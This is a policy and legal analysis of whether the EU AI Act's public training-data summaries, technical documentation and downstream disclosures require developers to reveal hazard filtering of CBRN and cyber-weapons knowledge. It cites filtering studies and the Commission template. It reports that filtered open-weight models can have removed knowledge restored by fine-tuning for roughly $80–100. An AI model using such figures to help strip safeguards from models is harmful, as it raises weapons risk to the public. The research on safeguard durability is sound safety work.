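# EU AI Act training-data summaries and the disclosure of hazard filtering

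## What is hazard filtering, and what must developers disclose under the EU AI Act?

Hazard filtering is the removal of material from an AI model's training data because it could help someone cause serious harm, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or with cyber weapons. Developers filter so that a model never learns the subject, rather than learning it and then being trained to refuse questions about it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, requires developers of general-purpose AI models to describe their training data in a public summary and, in more detail, to regulators and to firms that build on the models. None of these requirements mentions hazard filtering by name, so whether a developer must disclose a filter depends on how general wording about training content and data curation applies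 to material the developer removed before training.

### How a filter works

A language model learns by predicting text, such as web pages, scientific papers, books, code and forum posts. This text is its training data, and developers count it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Later stages use smaller, more carefully chosen collections. A hazard filter sorts the data before training.

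*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, gives one of the fullest public accounts of hazard filtering. The team trained models from scratch with and without a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of those terms without further review, which covered about 92% of the pretraining data. The remaining documents could then go to a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a document was to contain hazardous knowledge. Documents that scored above a set threshold were removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

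The team could also skip the classifier and delete everything the keywords caught. In the smaller, more specialised collection used near the end of training, keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents, and adding the classifier lowered that to 4.96%. So two developers could both truthfully say that they "filter for biological hazards" while one removes nearly twice as many documents as the other.

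In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. At the threshold they chose, the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on tests of harmless capabilities did not drop significantly, though the researchers found that an overly aggressive filter mainly makes a model lose ordinary chemistry and biology knowledge.

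A developer can also exclude a whole source or category without scoring individual documents. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

A typical target would be a published virology paper reporting which mutations appeared when H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals. Such a paper is legal to publish and useful to people who work on vaccines, and the test that O'Brien and colleagues used to measure hazardous knowledge has a question on this point. Filters also remove documents by mistake. The two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* deleted a Wikipedia article on a 2020 college basketball tournament in Texas, apparently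 because the article mentions that COVID-19 ended the event early. The team thinks its rate of such mistakes was probably high.

### Why an outsider would want to know

Knowing about a filter helps people judge how durable a model's safeguards are. Anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train it further, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo a learned refusal. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject. This is a large improvement on other methods but still a modest barrier. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text to train on, and they restored the lost abilities of their own largest protein model for about $80. A filtered model can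 also use hazardous information that a user pastes into the conversation or that a search tool retrieves. A regulator or researcher who reads only that a developer "filtered" the data therefore learns little about the remaining risk.

Firms that build on a model have a more practical interest in disclosure. A company making software for infectious-disease laboratories would want to know if its supplier had removed some of the virology literature from the training data, because the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge may not show up in general test scores.

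Developers have told outsiders little about their filtering. In the model card for its 2025 open-weight model, OpenAI wrote that it had "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training", especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes that sentence and also quotes Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, on the big companies' secrecy: "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." Biderman attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright claims. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements of developers who had mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how, how much, or whether it had worked. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*,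 which scores companies on openness, found that training data in general "continues to be opaque".

"Disclosing a filter" can thus mean several things, and it helps to keep five levels apart:

1. Existence: the developer removed material because it was hazardous.
2. Subjects: which hazards the filter covers, for example biology and chemistry but not cyber weapons.
3. Method: keywords, classifiers, blocked sources or a mixture, and at which stages of training.
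4. Strictness: where the developer set the threshold, or what share of documents came out.
5. Items: the particular documents, websites or datasets removed.

OpenAI's sentence discloses that a filter exists and roughly which subjects it covers. *Deep Ignorance* also discloses how strict its filter is, with code and percentages, but the team withheld the collection of removed documents as a precaution and printed only a dozen samples. These levels of disclosure differ in their risks to developers and their value to readers, so a rule can require one without requiring the rest.

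### The three channels

The European Commission's *Article 53* (consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) sets out three separate duties to describe a model. Under the Act, a "provider" is the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

The first duty, in Article 53(1)(d), requires a provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The provider must use the form that the Commission issued on 24 July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must appear on the provider's website by the day the model goes on the EU market, and also wherever the provider distributes the model. If the provider later trains the model on further data that changes the summary's content, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

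The notice says the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights under EU law. It also lists data protection, non-discrimination, fair competition and scientific research as purposes, including research into the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used". That last purpose gives safety researchers some support. But a recital to the Act (an introductory passage that guides its interpretation) says the summary should be "generally comprehensive" and not technically detailed, and the Commission designed the form as a minimum, with optional boxes for anything a provider wishes to add.

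Article 53(1)(a) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The public does not receive this documentation, and the Act's confidentiality rules bind regulators who do. Its minimum contents, listed in *Annex XI* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the provider's methods for curating its data.

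Article 53(1)(b) serves downstream providers, meaning firms that build someone else's model into their own AI systems. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a medical device company that puts an existing model into a tool for clinical decisions. Such a firm is entitled to the information it needs to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and to meet its own legal duties. The entitlement covers firms that "intend to integrate" the model, so a firm can ask before it has built anything. The minimum list of information in the European Commission's *Annex XII* also includes curation methods, but the model's provider may protect its trade secrets.

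### Who is covered, and since when

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, whether or not the provider charges for them. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release, so a company that trains a model only to test a filter and never releases it does not have to file anything. Specialised biological models such as Evo 2 are probably excluded too because they lack generality, although Maiwald and colleagues describe data filtering as the preferred safeguard for such models.

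A firm that modifies an existing model heavily enough can become the provider of a new one. Its public summary then needs to cover only the data used for the modification, with a reference to the original model. Any disclosure of a filter applied in the original pretraining would still belong in the original developer's filings.

Open-source models get a partial exemption. If the licence lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights together with information on architecture and usage, the provider does not have to provide documentation to the AI Office under point (a) or to downstream firms under point (b). Models released under a restrictive licence do not qualify, even if their weights are public. The exemption also does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class, whose extra duties begin at 10²⁵ computing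 operations used in training. All open-source providers must still publish the public summary.

By the usual rule of thumb, the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2 × 10²² operations to train, less than a four-hundredth of the threshold. Of the three channels, only the public summary would apply to an open-source model of that size on the EU market. Yet filtering matters most for openly released models, because their developers cannot watch how people use them or withdraw copies already downloaded.

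All three duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its powers to demand information, order changes and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. This later deadline covers GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and whose filters it later reused. Providers of these older models may also leave gaps in the public summary if the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to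 recover, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Lawmakers hurried the amendment through to change the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 53.

### Forcing, permitting and avoiding disclosure

A duty *forces* disclosure if a truthful and complete filing must reveal the filter. For example, a form that told developers to list every category of content they had removed would force them to reveal that the filter exists and what subjects it covers. A duty *permits* disclosure if the filing has room to mention the filter but would be complete without it, as with an empty box headed "other information". A duty *avoids* disclosure if its wording steers the filing away from the filter, for example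 by defining the subject of a question so that it excludes hazard filtering. A question only about spam removal would do this, though a developer could still mention the filter elsewhere on the form.

The test applies to the wording of the duty, not to what a particular company chooses to write, and the answer can differ between levels of disclosure. A developer answering a regulator's question about curation methods might have to disclose that a filter exists, but it could remain unclear whether the developer must also state the threshold. "Truthful and complete" is close to the European Commission's standard for the public summary, which providers should fill in "in good faith and in an accurate and comprehensive manner".

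This distinction determines what a reader can infer from a filing that never mentions a filter. If a duty requires disclosure, a compliant provider that doesn't mention a filter did not filter for hazards. If the duty only permits disclosure, or avoids it, the provider may have used a strict filter, a token one or none at all.

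## Can a reader tell from the listed data sources what was left out?

The template for the public summary has three sections. In section 1, the provider identifies itself and the model and describes the training data as a whole. In section 2, it lists the data sources, and in section 3, it describes some of its data processing. Sections 1 and 2 cover the data used for training, which excludes any documents that a hazard filter removed. A reader of these sections could therefore detect the filter only by noticing that something was missing.

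Filling in the form for two models that differ only in their filtering would show how visible that gap is. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a pair. Both models started with 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a public collection of web text, and finished with 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. For one model, the team used its keyword blocklist, without the classifier, to remove 8.42% of the documents in the first stage. It repeated a little of the remaining text so that both models trained on a total of 550 billion tokens.

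The two models are probably too small to need a summary. The team used about 3 × 10²² computing operations per model, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers gives 10²³ as the indicative minimum for a general-purpose model. Comparing them is still informative, because almost every answer in sections 1 and 2 of the summary would be the same for both.

### Size and types of content

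In the European Commission's template, the provider ticks one of three size bands for each modality (text, images, audio, video). The bands for text are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The cutoffs are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The template applies these bands to the data "after pre-processing and before the training of the model", so the provider counts what remains after filtering.

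Both EleutherAI models fall in the middle band for text. A more typical commercial model might start from 15 trillion tokens. If a filter removes 1% of them, 14.85 trillion remain, and the provider still ticks "more than 10 trillion". The filter would have to remove a third of the corpus to bring it into the band below.

Published experiments suggest that 1% is realistic for a narrow filter and too low for a crude or broad one. O'Brien and colleagues also built a lenient version of their filter, which removed a document only if the classifier scored it at least 0.5, compared with 0.0105 in their standard two-stage version. The lenient filter removed 0.94% of the first-stage documents. *RedSage* (2026) is a useful guide for cyber weapons, although it describes a model built to be good at cybersecurity. Its developers used a classifier to find all the cybersecurity text in FineWeb, another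 public web collection, and found about 125 million documents, which held 0.52% of the tokens. *DETER* (2026) reports an experiment with a filter covering all of medicine, which removed 20% of the tokens in an educational web corpus.

| Filter | Share of corpus | What would remain of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All cybersecurity text (*RedSage*) | 0.52% of tokens | 14.92 trillion |
| Hazardous biology, lenient classifier (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.94% of documents | 14.86 trillion |
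| Hazardous biology, keywords only (O'Brien and colleagues) | 8.42% of documents | 13.74 trillion |
| All of medicine (*DETER*) | 20% of tokens | 12.00 trillion |

The two middle rows assume that the removed documents were of average length. Scientific papers tend to be longer than web pages, so the loss in tokens could be larger. Even so, none of these filters removes nearly enough to move the corpus into a lower band. A filter that covered biology, chemistry, nuclear science and cyber weapons together would remove more than any one of the narrow filters, but how much more depends mainly on the threshold the developer set.

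Narrower bands would not show a reader what was left out. The European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025), a draft presented in January of that year, would have had providers give an actual number of tokens, but only the number after filtering, with nothing to compare it to. Developers can also top up a filtered corpus to its original size. When Chen and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models at Anthropic, they drew the filtered dataset from a larger initial pool so that both datasets had the same number of examples. The bands also no longer distinguish between models of very different sizes. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard found a 3-billion-parameter open model in the same top band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

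Next to the size bands, the provider gives a general description of the types of content "included in the training data", such as scientific text, press publications or source code. If the provider removes the most sensitive virology papers, the corpus still contains scientific text, so the description stays the same. It would change only if the provider removed a whole type, such as all source code.

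Section 1 also has a field for "other relevant characteristics" of the data, where a provider could reasonably write that the corpus excludes certain weapons-relevant subjects. But the examples given for this field are national, regional and demographic features, and the provider only has to supply information that is readily available, relevant and practicable to describe. The field therefore allows a provider to disclose such exclusions but does not require it. The same is true of the optional comment boxes throughout sections 1 and 2.

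### Public datasets and the partial-use instruction

Section 2 starts with publicly available datasets, which third parties compile and anyone can download for free. The provider must name and link each "large" one. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for a given modality, measured after filtering. The January draft set the threshold at 5%. For smaller datasets, the provider only has to describe the content in general terms.

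Within sections 1 and 2, the instructions for large datasets come closest to requiring providers to disclose what they left out. A provider that used only part of a dataset must "indicate the general approach to selecting those parts". Whether this covers hazard filtering depends on whether a filtered dataset counts as partly used.

The ordinary meaning of the instruction favours disclosure. A developer that deletes 8.42% of the documents in DCLM has trained on part of DCLM, and it selected that part by rejecting documents with too many terms from a biology blocklist. The instruction makes no exception for removals done for safety. Disclosure would also fit the Commission's standard of comprehensive reporting and its aim of supporting research into risks.

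The argument against starts from the opening note to section 2, where the Commission defines a dataset as "a single, pre-packaged collection of data" and says that filtering such a collection should not count as creating a new dataset that the provider must list separately. A provider could conclude that a filtered DCLM is still DCLM, and that it has used the whole dataset after ordinary cleaning. On this view, "parts" means something more like instalments. The template mentions datasets downloadable "in predefined chunks" and gives snapshots of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as an example. A provider that took only the 2024 snapshots, or only the French pages, would be selecting parts.

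There is also a practical argument against counting all filtering as partial use. Nearly every developer removes duplicates and low-quality pages from web data, so nearly every provider would have to explain its selection for every large dataset, and the condition introduced by "if" in the instruction would almost always be met. The Commission also says it designed the form to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

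On balance, the wording favours disclosure. The note about new datasets means a provider need not list DCLM twice, once in its original form and once in its filtered form, but it does not settle what the provider must say within the entry. The confidentiality point is also weaker than it looks, since a "general approach" is much less detailed than a "precise manner". A provider could still make a reasonable argument for the narrower view, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template mentions the list of large public datasets without explaining partial use, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

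Even a provider that accepts the broader reading may not have to reveal much. Suppose it removed 60% of a dataset for poor quality and 1% for hazards. It might write that it "selected documents using automated quality and safety classifiers". That sentence fairly describes the general approach, but "safety" could refer to pornography or abusive language as easily as to nerve agents. A provider might even omit the word "safety", arguing that quality filtering did nearly all the selecting, although this would be harder to square with the duty to be comprehensive. At most, the instruction requires a provider to disclose that a filter exists, but not which subjects it covers, what threshold it uses or which items it removed.

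The two EleutherAI models show the same limit. The unfiltered model also used only part of DCLM, because the team took 500 billion tokens from a deduplicated version. Both models' summaries would therefore describe some data selection, and a reader could learn about the hazard filtering only if one of them mentioned the blocklist.

Newer filtering methods make the instruction harder to apply. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual passages and left the rest of each document in the corpus, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In one version, a placeholder replaced each flagged token. In the other, the flagged tokens stayed in the model's input as context, but the training process ignored the model's predictions of them, so it had little chance to learn them. A provider using the second version could say,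 with some justification, that it had fed the entire dataset into the model and had no selection of parts to report.

### Filtered datasets with names of their own

A dataset's name can reveal a filter when someone other than the provider did the filtering. Evo 2's genome data, with its missing viruses, is one example. Maiwald and colleagues give another example, ESM3-open, a protein model whose training data leaves out a large set of viral proteins. If the provider of a general-purpose model trained on a public copy of one of these collections and had to name it, anyone who looked up the name would find the exclusion in the collection's documentation. The summary would then disclose that a filter existed, which subjects it covered, and perhaps how much it removed, even if the provider never mentioned filtering.

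This route works only if the collection passes the 3% test. A set of genomes would probably fail if the provider counted it as text alongside trillions of tokens from the web, but it would pass easily if the provider reported genetic sequences as a separate modality under "other", where the set might make up most of the data.

The list of data sources does not show whether a provider filtered a dataset itself before training on it. A filtered collection does not count as a new dataset, so a provider that downloads DCLM and removes the hazardous documents still lists DCLM and links to the original. The link leads to the unfiltered text, including documents the model was never trained on.

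### Crawled websites

Providers also collect web pages with their own crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy their content. Providers must name these crawlers, describe their purpose and behaviour, give the period of collection, and describe the types of websites and content collected. They must also list the top 10% of all domains by the amount of content supplied. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

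A large provider that crawled a million domains would list 100,000 of them, while a small firm with the same crawl would list only 1,000. The list covers domains whose content the provider both scraped and used for training, so a site that the provider blocked completely should not appear, but a site that lost only some of its pages to a filter almost certainly will.

Under a simple model, a document-level filter would barely change the list. In this model, a site's size is inversely proportional to its rank, so the site ranked 20,000th supplies half as much text as the site ranked 10,000th. If a filter removes 1% of the text from the site ranked 50,000th, that site falls to about 50,500th and stays on the list. Only sites that started between about 99,000th and 100,000th could drop off by losing 1%. A specialist site ranked 20,000th would have to lose 80% of its text to drop off. If the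 filter removes the same share from every site, no ranks change.

Even this may overstate the effect. The template ranks domains by "the size of the content scraped", which could mean the amount the crawler collected before any filtering. If so, removing some of a site's pages would not change its rank. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that it was unclear how providers should measure size and whether the 10% applied to each modality separately or to all of them together. The January draft had called for a separate list for each modality.

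Blocking a whole site leaves a gap in the list, but the gap is weak evidence of hazard filtering. A site might be missing because it is small, its owner refused crawlers, its pages were behind a paywall, or the provider judged them low quality. The provider might also have obtained the site's pages through Common Crawl, in which case it would report them as a public dataset and would not have to list their domains.

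Some invented numbers show how much a reader could infer. Suppose a reader suspects that a provider blocked a certain virology site as hazardous, and puts the chance at 30% before seeing the list. If the provider did block it, the site will be missing. If it did not, suppose there is still a 60% chance that the site is missing for some other reason. Now imagine 100 such sites. The provider blocked 30, and all 30 are missing. Of the other 70, 42 are missing anyway. So 72 sites are missing in total, and the provider blocked 30 of them:

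0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.30 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 42%

After finding the site missing, the reader estimates a 42% chance that the provider blocked it, up from 30%. It is still more likely that the provider did not block it.

The result depends heavily on the 60%. With a full-length list, an ordinary domain has a 90% chance of being missing just because the list stops at the top tenth, so its absence raises the estimated chance that it was blocked only to 32%. For a very large site that would be missing only 10% of the time without a block, the estimate would rise to 81%. A reader can therefore learn something substantial from a site's absence only if the site is so big that its presence was close to certain. Those are also the sites that a developer has most reason to filter page by page, since blocking a major archive of biomedical papers would deprive the model of a great deal of harmless knowledge.

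Several missing sites could be stronger evidence than one. Suppose the reader's 30% is now the chance that the provider blocks virology sites as a policy, and three such sites are missing. If each had an independent 60% chance of being missing anyway, the estimate would rise to about 66%. But absences often share a cause. If all three sites belong to one publisher that refuses crawlers, their absences count as one piece of evidence, and the estimate rises only to about 42%.

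A site's presence on the list is clearer evidence than its absence, though it shows less. If a virology site is listed, the provider did not block it completely, but may still have removed the few papers it considered most worrying.

For sites below the cut-off, the Commission recommends that providers voluntarily tell people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, whether they scraped and used content from a particular domain. A journal publisher could therefore ask whether its site was used but was too small to list. If the provider said it had not used the site, the publisher would still not know why.

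### Licensed, private, user and synthetic data

The provider gives less detail about the remaining sources, and a hazard filter would be even harder to see there. Maynard points out that the form shows whether a provider used a kind of source, but not how much of it.

For licensed data, the provider states whether it has commercial licences from rights holders or their representatives, and for which modalities. A company that licensed a publisher's entire archive and then removed the papers on enhancing viruses would give the same answers as one that trained on the whole archive.

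For other private datasets, the provider names the main ones if they are publicly known. Otherwise it gives a general description of their modality, language and content, for example whether they include personal or copyrighted data. A reader could tell that a dataset had been filtered only if it was already known to be filtered.

For user data, the provider states whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products. Its answers would be the same if it had deleted every conversation about making pathogens.

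In the part of the template on synthetic data, the provider must identify the AI models whose outputs it used for training. This part excludes the use of AI models "to clean or enrich data", so the provider does not need to mention a hazard filter's AI classifier here.

The "Other sources" category covers material such as scanned books and datasets labelled by people the provider hired. A developer may well pay biologists to label documents as hazardous or harmless, but if it uses the labels only to train the filter, they are not training data for the general-purpose model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, about a third of them examples of the material they wanted to remove. A provider that did the same would have assembled a large collection of sensitive text that does not belong in its list of sources.

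### Models built on other models

A firm that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model reports only the data it added. Few firms will become providers this way, because the Commission's guidelines require the modification to use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

Undoing a hazard filter takes far less training than would make someone who modifies a model its provider. The longest attack on EleutherAI's filtered models used about 300 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the original training data. Someone who restored the missing knowledge this way and released the result in the EU would therefore owe no summary. If the original developer's summary mentioned the filter, it would remain accurate about the original model but would mislead anyone who relied on it for the modified one.

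A similar rule applies when a provider builds new versions of its own model. If a new version needs a separate summary, that summary can be limited to the data used for the further training, with a link to the original model's summary. Only the original's summary could show a trace of a pretraining filter, and if the original is old enough to have the 2027 deadline, that summary may not appear until then.

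## Does the question about illegal content cover weapons-relevant data?

Section 3 of the template is the only part of the public summary that deals directly with material the provider kept out of its training data. In section 3.1, the provider explains how it respects copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining (automated analysis of content, which includes AI training). Section 3.2 covers the removal of illegal content, and section 3.3 is an optional field for other information.

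A provider could in principle describe a hazard filter in either of the last two fields. But most of what such a filter removes is lawful to publish, so it falls outside section 3.2, and the provider can complete the form correctly without mentioning the filter.

### What section 3.2 asks for

The field is a single box headed "General description of measures taken". The instructions above it determine what the provider must write. In them, the European Commission asks about measures to avoid or remove "illegal content under Union law", and gives blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers as examples. It specifically names three kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, terrorist content, and the unauthorised use of works protected by intellectual property rights.

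The question in section 3.2 covers a filter only if it removes illegal content, even though hazard filters use the same tools. A provider must describe a classifier that finds terrorist propaganda, but need not describe an otherwise identical one that finds virology papers, unless the papers are illegal.

The phrase "under Union law" narrows the question further by leaving out material that only a single member state forbids. The Commission also says providers need not disclose "specific details" of their internal business practices or trade secrets, so they can keep a threshold or a list of blocked websites private. It calls removal measures "advisable" where the data is likely to include illegal material, so the template does not itself require anyone to filter.

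The list of three kinds of content is open-ended, because the words "in particular" come before it. If some other EU law made certain weapons-relevant documents illegal, a provider that removed them for that reason would have to describe the measure, even if the documents were not terrorist content.

The Commission asks about illegal content because, according to its explanatory notice, a model might reproduce it and spread it at scale. This makes sense for abuse images and pirated novels, where the copy itself does harm. Hazard filtering addresses a different problem, since a model can generate instructions for growing a pathogen without repeating a sentence from any paper it was trained on. The Commission's reason therefore gives little support for reading "illegal" to mean "dangerous".

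### The exclusion for data selection

The last sentence of the instructions excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". A developer might, for instance, select more well-written code so that its model programs better. A hazard filter is instead meant to make the model worse at one subject, and it is not obvious whether the exclusion covers that too.

The Commission's only example concerns raising capability, which supports a narrow reading of this exclusion. Lawyers often interpret a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, and doing so here would limit the exclusion to choices made to improve performance. Those choices also have the most commercial value. A competitor would probably gain more from a method for selecting good code than from learning that a rival had removed papers on nerve agents.

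On the other hand, "for example" normally introduces an illustration, not a limit. Removing documents to shape what a model can do is a data selection practice in the ordinary sense, whether it raises or lowers a capability. The two aims can also be hard to separate, because a developer that replaces documents on hazardous chemistry with mathematics lowers one capability and raises another in the same step.

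The exclusion cannot cover every kind of data selection. Removing terrorist propaganda is also selection, so if all selection were excluded, there would be nothing left to disclose under section 3.2. The most sensible reading is that the exclusion covers selection done for reasons other than the illegality of the content. On this reading, it applies to selection meant to lower a model's capability as well as selection meant to raise it.

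A filter that removes only lawful documents falls outside section 3.2 with or without the exclusion, because it doesn't remove illegal content. The exclusion matters when a hazard filter also removes illegal documents. Suppose a provider builds a classifier to keep its model from learning weapons instructions, and the classifier removes some terrorist manuals along with many scientific papers. The provider might argue that the whole filter is data selection, because its aim was to limit the model's capability, not to address illegality. The instructions give this argument some support, since measures taken "to avoid or remove" illegal content could mean measures with that purpose.

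But the argument is weak, because the filter did remove terrorist content, which the Commission names, and providers have to complete the form comprehensively and in good faith. The provider should at least describe the filter as a measure against terrorist content. It does not have to add that most of the removed documents were lawful.

### When is weapons-relevant material illegal?

The Commission's template does not define terrorist content. The natural place to look for a definition is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), which requires online hosting services to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. The regulation does not govern AI training data, but it shows what the EU means by the term.

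According to *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), the definition in Article 2(7) includes instructions for making or using explosives, firearms, other weapons or hazardous substances. The instructions count only if they are "for the purpose of committing or contributing to" a terrorist offence. Article 1(3) exempts material shared with the public for education, journalism, art or research, or to prevent or counter terrorism.

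A recital to the European Union's regulation mentions CBRN substances by name, so the definition clearly extends to the subjects that hazard filters target. Whether it covers particular material depends on the material's purpose. Under the same recital, authorities should consider the material's wording, context and potential for harm. Another important factor is whether the material comes from a person or group on the EU's terrorist list.

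Four kinds of document show how this works.

A terrorist group's bomb-making instructions fit the definition of terrorist content, especially if the group is on the EU list. A provider that uses a blocklist or classifier to remove them must describe the measure in general terms. However, a university archive that makes the same instructions available for research could rely on the exemption, so the same text could be terrorist content on one website and lawful on another.

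A peer-reviewed paper on how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals is published for research, so it is not terrorist content, even if it might be useful to an attacker. A provider that removes the paper as hazardous does not have to disclose the removal. If the provider instead removed a pirated copy because it had no right to use it, section 3.2 would cover the removal, since the Commission lists the unauthorised use of protected works as illegal content.

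A chemistry textbook may explain how to make toxic or explosive compounds, but it is exempt as educational material and has no terrorist purpose anyway. If a bomb-making manual describes the same reaction, a keyword filter could remove both documents for containing the same terms, but only the manual's removal would come under section 3.2.

**Published exploit code.** An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. Security researchers publish exploits to help people test and repair their systems, and code published for this reason is not terrorist content. The definition of terrorist content might cover an exploit that a terrorist group posted with instructions for attacking a hospital's network, because it includes "other specific methods or techniques" for committing terrorist offences. Separately, a 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires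 member states to punish people who distribute hacking tools intending them to be used for certain computer crimes. This offence also depends on intention, so code that would normally be lawful in a public repository for security testing might be unlawful if offered for sale on a criminal forum. A provider that blocks such forums because their content is illegal should describe this in section 3.2.

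In each case, whether the material is illegal depends on who published it and why. A hazard filter usually uses only the text. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built estimated whether a document contained hazardous biological knowledge, not whether its author had a terrorist purpose. A provider may therefore not know how many of the documents it removed were illegal.

Most of the experts interviewed by FRA also thought the definition should be clearer, including a majority of those from the authorities that apply it. Some pointed out that the underlying definitions come from criminal law, where a court considers a person's intent as well as their actions. The interviewees had the most difficulty with incitement, especially material that glorifies terrorism, so the definition may be easier to apply to weapons instructions than to propaganda.

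### Which filters a provider must describe

The following table applies the wording of section 3.2 to some filters that a developer might use.

| What the filter removes | Must the provider describe it in section 3.2? |
|---|---|
| Known terrorist manuals | Yes, in general terms |
| Whole websites run by terrorist groups | Yes, in general terms |
| Scientific papers on dangerous pathogens | No |
| Textbook chapters on toxic compounds | No |
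| Exploit code published by security researchers | No |
| Hacking tools distributed for criminal use | Probably, if the provider removes them as illegal |
| All weapons instructions, whatever their source | Yes, but only as a measure against illegal content |

The last row is the most likely to mislead a reader. For example, a broad filter might remove 100,000 documents, of which 200 are terrorist manuals and the rest are lawful papers, textbooks and forum posts. The provider could write that it "uses keyword lists and classifiers to remove terrorist content, including instructions for making weapons". This is true and probably satisfies section 3.2, but it does not mention the other 99,800 documents. Another provider that removed only the 200 manuals could write the same sentence, so a reader could not tell which model was trained on the lawful documents.

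Providers may write even less than that. The digital policy organisation Open Future argued in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that a company could technically comply by writing, "We implemented appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms". That sentence may not be enough, because it doesn't describe any measure and the Commission expects accurate and comprehensive answers. Naming keyword lists and classifiers would be safer, but readers would learn no more about weapons-relevant data.

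Section 3.2 therefore doesn't require disclosure, in the sense used in this report, of filtering for lawful weapons-relevant data. A filter aimed only at such data is outside the question, and a provider can describe a filter that also catches illegal material without revealing that it removes lawful data too.

### The optional field

In section 3.3, the European Commission encourages providers to volunteer other information about data processing, including measures taken before or after training. The information should be relevant to "the respect and exercise of rights protected under Union law".

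Hazard filtering is clearly a data processing measure taken before training. Its connection to rights is less direct, because no EU law gives the public a right to know what a model can teach about weapons. Still, at least two good arguments support including it here. The Commission's notice connects the summary to the freedom of science, and researchers studying a model's risks would want to know about a filter. A filter can also matter to copyright holders. If a provider removed a journal's virology papers before training, its publisher has a reason to know, since the removal affects whether the provider trained the model on them.

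A provider could therefore use section 3.3 to say that it removed hazardous biology and chemistry data, and to explain how. The Commission allows providers to disclose more than the minimum throughout the form, so such an entry would be acceptable even if its link to rights were doubtful. Disclosure can range from the existence of a filter to the individual items removed, but all of it is optional, and a provider may leave the box empty.

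### How "unwanted" became "illegal"

An earlier draft of the form would have required much more. On 17 January 2025, the European AI Office presented an outline with a field called "Removal of unwanted content". Providers would have had to describe the content they "deemed unwanted" and list the measures they took to avoid or remove it. The outline gave the same examples of measures as the final version: blacklists, keywords and model-based classifiers.

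| | January 2025 draft | July 2025 template |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Whatever the provider considers unwanted | Content illegal under EU law |
| Must the provider describe that content? | Yes | No |
| What it must provide on measures | A list | A general description |
| Data selection practices | No exclusion | Excluded |

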